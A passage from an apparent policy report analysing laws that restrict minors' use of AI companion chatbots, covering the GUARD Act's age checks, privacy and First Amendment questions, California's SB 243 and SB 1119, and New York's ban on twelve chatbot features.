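| Challenge age | Minors admitted | Adults asked for further proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4,800 | 47,700 |
| 25 | 1,600 | 82,800 |
| 28 | 400 | 136,800 |
| 31 | 100 | 194,400 |

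These figures probably understate the burden on adults, because NIST's average gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71 and companion chatbot users are likely to skew younger. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithm accepted only 24% of 20-year-olds, so about three in four would have to prove their age another way.

The committee's rewrite made this two-stage approach possible by dropping a rule in the introduced version that required a company to put every user through every check it used. Under that rule, a company that kept identity documents as a fallback would have had to demand them from everyone.

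The Act also leaves companies much discretion over the threshold. The ban applies once the check "determines that an individual is a minor", so a company with a reasonable process would probably not break the law by admitting the 1,600 minors in the table. A company that set a higher challenge age would lose adult customers. How well the Act protected minors would therefore depend on how strictly regulators and courts interpreted "reasonable certainty".

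### The privacy objection

EFF argues that every form of age verification is dangerous. Stored documents attract hackers, identity checks can link a person's name to intimate conversations, and some people, including undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse, avoid any system that requires them to identify themselves. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision. A fallback ID check can therefore create the store of documents that face estimation was meant to avoid.

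The GUARD Act addresses some of the privacy risks of age checks. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell or share it. The reported version extends these duties to the contractors that carry out the checks, and bars contractors closely tied to countries such as China and Russia. Breaking these rules could bring the same fine as giving a known minor access.

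The limit on keeping data is weaker. Companies could keep it for as long as reasonably necessary to verify age "or maintain compliance with this Act". A company that expects an investigation could argue that it needs the data to prove it checked ages. EFF also points out that periodic re-verification forces companies either to keep the data or to collect it again. Congress could fix much of this by requiring companies to delete the data within days and keep only a record that the user passed.

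An age check does not have to determine and record who a user is, contrary to EFF's claim. Face estimation does not identify anyone, and a bank or phone maker can confirm that a user is an adult without sharing the user's name. But the Act does not require companies to use these methods or to store age data separately from conversations. It also does not guarantee an alternative for adults who lack documents and look young.

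*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an ITIF paper (Ambrose, 2026), proposes a different system. Parents could mark a device as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block the user. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would collect no new data. However, apps would treat a child as an adult if the parents never marked the device or the child borrowed an unmarked one. These may often be the children with the least supervision.

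### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

A legal challenge to the GUARD Act would rest mainly on the First Amendment's protection of speech. Supporters of a ban can cite the May 2025 ruling in *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News reported, and that she was not prepared to hold that they were.

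The ruling helps supporters of a ban less than it seems to. Conway limited it to "this stage" of the case and also found that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Barring minors from the chatbots would directly restrict that right, even if the company had no speech rights of its own.

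AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision a mistake. The free speech group FIRE argued in a brief that it broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that companies have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement then ended the case, and other judges do not have to follow the ruling.

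### Minors' rights and the standard of review

Minors have speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The justices accepted that states can keep some sexual material from children, but refused to let them create a similar exception for violence. They also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because they are interactive. California's studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused harm. Such proof is also largely missing for companion chatbots.

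In *Brown*, the Court applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. It requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court used an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the checks burdened adults only incidentally.

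That reasoning would support age checks for sexual role-play, but it does not easily extend to the rest of the GUARD Act. The Act would also keep a 17-year-old from talking to a chatbot that plays a fictional detective or one that consoles them after a death. Minors have a right to receive most such speech, so a court would have good reason to apply strict scrutiny. Congress seems to have anticipated this. The bill's findings use the language of strict scrutiny, calling the protection of children a "compelling governmental interest". The committee also added a clause to preserve the rest of the Act if a court strikes down part of it. But declaring an interest compelling doesn't show that a total ban is the least restrictive way to serve it, especially when the bill does not let parents consent.

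Since *Paxton*, lower courts have disagreed about age checks on services that are not mainly sexual:

- In Virginia, a federal judge blocked age checks for social media in February 2026, finding that they burdened both adults' and minors' access to protected speech, according to Law360's *Judge* (2026).
- In Nebraska, a judge blocked age verification and parental consent rules in June but kept a requirement for a parental monitoring dashboard, as MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported.
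- In Ohio, an appeals court restored a law that requires parental consent for children under 16 to use social media, according to ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026).

In *netchoice*, Masnick and Gellis of the technology site Techdirt treat the Ohio decision as a sign that judges are extending *Paxton* well beyond pornography. If they are right, the GUARD Act has a better chance in court than *Brown* suggests. But Ohio's law lets parents consent, so the decision would not settle whether Congress can impose a ban that parents cannot lift.

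A federal court acknowledged suicides after chatbot conversations but still blocked the age checks and parental consent rules in Texas's app store law, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act on Free Speech* (2025). An appeals court later let the law take effect, and on 6 July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to stop it while the appeal continues, Inside Privacy reports. The Supreme Court's order does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

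### The argument that a ban regulates design

Defenders of a ban answer that it regulates a product's design, not its speech. They say companies build in memory, a persona and simulated affection to keep people talking, and that Congress can restrict these features as it would a dangerous toy.

Courts have reached different results on similar arguments about social media. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block the state's rules on personalised feeds, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged as a burden on speech (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). But Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that another judge blocked an Arkansas ban on harmful designs, algorithms and features because it covered too much protected speech.

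The committee made the bill harder to defend as a regulation of design when it removed the reference to design from the definition. A judge would have to read a chatbot's replies to decide whether they suggest affection or respond to emotional disclosures, which looks much more like regulating content. A rule against storing a child's confidences from one session to the next would be easier to defend as a rule about design.

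The 2026 litigation over AI itself has not resolved this. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of people, but the judge refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all. If the court considers that request in full, it may have to decide whether minors have a right to use a general-purpose chatbot.

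### What companies have done voluntarily

A company can exclude minors without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment restricts only the government. On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley filed the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. To identify minors, the company combined its own age-inference model with checks from the identity company Persona.

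Character.AI said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18. That figure leaves out children who entered a false birth date to appear older. The company's records could show how many accounts it restricted, but not how many of the teenagers using them came back claiming to be adults or moved to another service. Moving was probably easy, since Common Sense Media's testers had been able to get into rival services with a false birth date.

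Character.AI was also facing lawsuits and other pressures when it went bankrupt in October 2026, so the bankruptcy does not show that excluding minors ruined it. It did expose a gap in the GUARD Act's privacy rules. The Act bans transfers only of age-check data, so it would not have stopped a company from selling users' conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats ("42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats", TechSpot, November 2026). Character.AI later said that user data would go to the buyer, but that minors' accounts and data would not ("Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction", Character.AI, December 2026).

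Other companies set different limits. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18. OpenAI admits teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission and gives users it believes are minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters but left its general assistant available to them. Meta's policy is closer than the other two to the GUARD Act's distinction between companions and other chatbots, though Meta can reverse it at any time.

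### Italy and Australia

Italy acted against a companion chatbot without passing a new law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block those who said they were children. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data and had no age checks at the time of the order, and that the checks it added later were deficient. Data protection law let the regulator act without proving that Replika had harmed any child, but the United States has no comparable general privacy law.

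Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has taken an approach closer to a conditional ban. Industry codes that it registered in September 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. They require services to keep children away from sexually explicit material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check users' ages if a chatbot can produce such material. Companies that ignore a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Minors can still use companions that cannot produce this material, so the codes do not address emotional dependence on a chatbot whose replies are otherwise harmless.

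In October 2025, before those codes took effect, eSafety also ordered the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they were protecting children. Their answers, like those to the FTC's orders, could show how often the age checks fail.

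## Rules that let minors use chatbots but limit what the chatbots do

While the GUARD Act has waited for a vote, states have passed laws that leave minors free to use chatbots and regulate what the chatbots do. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, followed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. From lightest to strictest, these are the laws that matter most for minors, along with three on AI therapy:

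| Law | Main duty | Whom it covers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Notices and crisis referrals | All users | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Notices and a crisis protocol | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Anyone the violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Utah, 2025 | Notices and data limits for mental health chatbots | All users | Consumer protection agency | $2,500 per violation |
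| Nevada, 2025 | No claims that AI can provide mental health care | All users | State health officials | $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois, 2025 | No therapy by AI | All users | Licensing department | $10,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119, 2026 | Risk assessments, limits on behaviour, audits | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Public prosecutors and injured children | $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation |
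| New York S9051B, 2026 | Twelve banned features | Minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |

### Notices and crisis referrals

New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, uses the three-part definition of a companion that AB 1064 borrowed. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a company must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. It must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The same rules apply to adults and children, so companies don't have to check users' ages.

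California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed AB 1064, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its definition is wider, covering chatbots "capable of" meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT. The company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A company can avoid most of these extra duties by never asking users their ages.

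SB 243's reporting duty starts later, on 1 July 2027. Companies will tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. The data will show how often the safeguard worked as intended, but not how often a chatbot missed signs of suicide risk. The Legislature removed two provisions that were in earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces. One required independent audits, and the other restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines to keep people playing.

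Notices address Megan Garcia's complaint that the chatbot never told her son it was not human. They help less when a teenager already knows this and depends on the chatbot anyway. Crisis referrals have a similar weakness. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. SB 243 requires the protocol to prevent harmful content as well as provide referrals, but it sets no standard for how well the protocol must work.

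Many states have passed similar laws, some requiring more frequent reminders. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require them hourly for minors, according to Gluck and Fryc.

### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Utah regulate chatbots that offer mental health care. Illinois forbids therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists can use AI for administrative work. Nevada bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, limits advertising in the conversation, and bars companies from selling what users tell the chatbot.

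A ban on chatbot therapy removes the service even if it helps people, while Utah's rules give users better information and let them decide whether to use it. Neither approach does much about a companion chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager every night but isn't described as treatment.

### California's Adam's Law

After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media prepared a ballot initiative that would have barred children from some AI systems. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI prepared a rival initiative that largely restated existing law, and that under the terms of both, the one with more votes would prevail. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the act would require age assurance, parental controls and independent audits, and would prohibit emotional manipulation and advertising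 targeted at children. According to LAist, two other advocacy groups wrote to legislators that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability.

Most of these ideas became law through the Legislature instead. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 1119 in February 2026 with Bauer-Kahan as a coauthor. The Senate gave it final approval 39–0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it and said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

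Most of the law's duties start on 1 July 2027. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies rely on the age signal from the user's device or app store, with a fallback if there is none, or skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. Adults therefore do not have to show an identity document to use a companion chatbot.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess in writing how it could harm children and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. If the company admits minors, it must also start them on restrictive settings that only a parent can change. These settings turn off notifications and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. They also turn off memory of earlier conversations, although 16- and 17-year-olds can reopen old conversations if the company does not use them to build a profile.

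The company must then take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing any of fourteen things to a child. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and giving praise "disproportionate to the context". The "reasonable measures" standard is easier to comply with than the one in AB 1064, under which the test would have been whether a chatbot was foreseeably capable of harm. A company that tested its product properly could defend itself even if the chatbot occasionally failed.

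If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text says it can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company has to attempt to tell a parent only if it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher describes a stronger requirement, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

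Companies must complete a first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and repeat it every two years. The auditor checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause, while the public gets a shorter summary. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This probably includes most specialist companion services, including some that Common Sense Media's testers found most dangerous.

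The timetable also seems to contain a mistake. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for a California law. The replacement duties start six months later. For those six months, neither law would require companies to remind minors to take breaks or to keep sexually explicit images from them. The Legislature could close the gap with a short amendment.

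### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Despite the name, the term includes general-purpose chatbots. The bill exempts internal business systems, as well as customer service, efficiency and research tools that cannot respond on other topics.

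A company may not give minors a chatbot that does any of the following:

- suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, including when it plays a fictional character
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presents replies as its own opinions or emotional appeals
- flatters the user
- raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
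- uses health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before
- deceives minors about being a machine that does not feel
- simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
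- puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

New York's law lets a company offer the restricted features only to users whose age it has checked, so an adult who declines the check gets the version for minors, even though the law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18. Under the GUARD Act, the same adult would lose the account. New York also requires more than one method of checking, at least one of which must work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the data from these checks immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it, a much tighter rule than the GUARD Act's.

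The Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, developed the bill with the state attorney general, Letitia James, and Common Sense Media. More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed it, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. Supporters argue that the features themselves are dangerous, so blocking the worst replies isn't enough. Hochul said that companies should not be selling children chatbots that encourage self-harm or act as "their friend or more" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). There is still little evidence on how months of attachment to a chatbot affect a child, but the case for the rules on self-harm, secrecy and sexual material does not depend on such evidence.

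Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, New York does not define the flattery it prohibits, whereas California prohibits praise that is out of proportion. New York's text also lacks California's "reasonable measures" wording, so a single bad reply could be a violation even if the company had tested carefully. The attorney general can clarify the terms by regulation, but companies had only nine weeks between the signing and the start date.

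### How close New York comes to an access ban

Opponents and supporters have both called the bill a ban. The Business Council, a state business lobby, said in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. The Senate announced a committee vote under the headline *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

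The law would affect the 16-year-old's three products, described earlier, in different ways. The role-play boyfriend would be illegal for minors because it consists almost entirely of features the law restricts, namely a human character, a relationship, questions about feelings and a memory. A fictional detective would probably be illegal for them too, even if it never flirted, since the first category covers any character that the chatbot presents as human. The law therefore comes close to banning minors from role-play services.

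Under New York's rules, minors could still use a homework helper. It might have to stop storing which topics a teenager finds hard, if those count as personal matters, and its developer would want to make its praise plainer. A general-purpose chatbot could still help with essays and respond when a teenager first mentioned a grandmother's death, but it could not claim to share the grief or bring up the death the next day. The GUARD Act would push companies to build roughly this kind of separate version for minors, but New York specifies what the version must leave out.

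Companies could still choose to admit only adults, which a small service might find cheaper than risking penalties of $25,000 per violation with no allowance for reasonable mistakes. New York could probably defend the memory rule as a regulation of design, but most of the other categories concern what the chatbot writes, so they could face the same First Amendment challenge as the GUARD Act.

### Lobbying over definitions

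Industry groups focused on who and what the two states' bills covered. In April 2026, CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) objected that some duties applied to "users", a term the bill did not define, and so could reach adults. Drafts reproduced by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators narrowed the risk assessment from harm to "users" to harm to "child users". Later amendments removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, as well as punitive damages and a yearly public report on the audits. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, but every change reduced companies' duties or potential liability.

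In New York, CCIA (2026) argued that the definitions were too vague to follow and would cover AI tutors and language apps. It wanted the law to protect only children under 13, and warned that a strict law could push teenagers towards foreign services that ignore it. The Business Council objected to two provisions that are not in the final law. One would have banned first-person pronouns, so that a shopping assistant could not say "I found three options for you", and the other would have allowed private individuals to sue.

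The industry did less well on scope. The version CCIA criticised covered every "advanced chatbot". The final law renames these products "covered AI companions" but defines them in almost the same words, so its scope is about the same. The rule on flattery became stricter. CCIA had objected to a ban on putting flattery above the user's safety, and the final law bans flattery whether or not it affects safety.

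### Other federal bills and preemption

Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act, introduced in September 2025, is one of several alternatives to the GUARD Act proposed in Congress. It would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent. Companies would have to check users' ages, link a minor's account to a parent's and tell the parent if the child expressed suicidal thoughts. The bill gives families more choice than the GUARD Act does, but it relies on parents to judge a product they rarely see in use, and it still requires age checks for adults.

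The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the same month, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Garcia and the Raines made similar claims under state law. Under the bill, future families would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to prove that it caused the harm, and a court could help them only after the harm had occurred.

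Two other bills have advanced further. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act had each passed a Senate committee by late summer 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc. The House package of 29 June, the KIDS Act, regulates chatbots much less than Cruz's bill does. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, both require a notice that the chatbot is not human, but the House package has only one other type of chatbot rule, while Cruz's bill has six others. Like the GUARD Act, all of these bills will expire if this Congress ends without passing them.

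Any of these federal bills could override state laws, which is known as preemption. New York and California could keep their stricter rules if Congress sets only a minimum, but a single national standard would override those rules wherever the federal law covers the same ground. A package as weak as the House's, combined with a broad preemption clause, could leave a teenager in New York with less protection than state law provides. A single standard would give companies one set of rules instead of many, which would help small developers, but a strict standard could do this as easily as a weak one.

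President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but his administration asked Congress not to preempt state child-safety laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). MultiState also suggested that the GUARD Act might preempt current state laws. The reported version of the Act would preserve any that are at least as protective, but it is unclear how a court would compare an access ban with a feature ban. California's two-hour limit would have little purpose for a companion that no minor could lawfully use. New York's rules would still matter for the many general-purpose chatbots that fall outside the federal definition.
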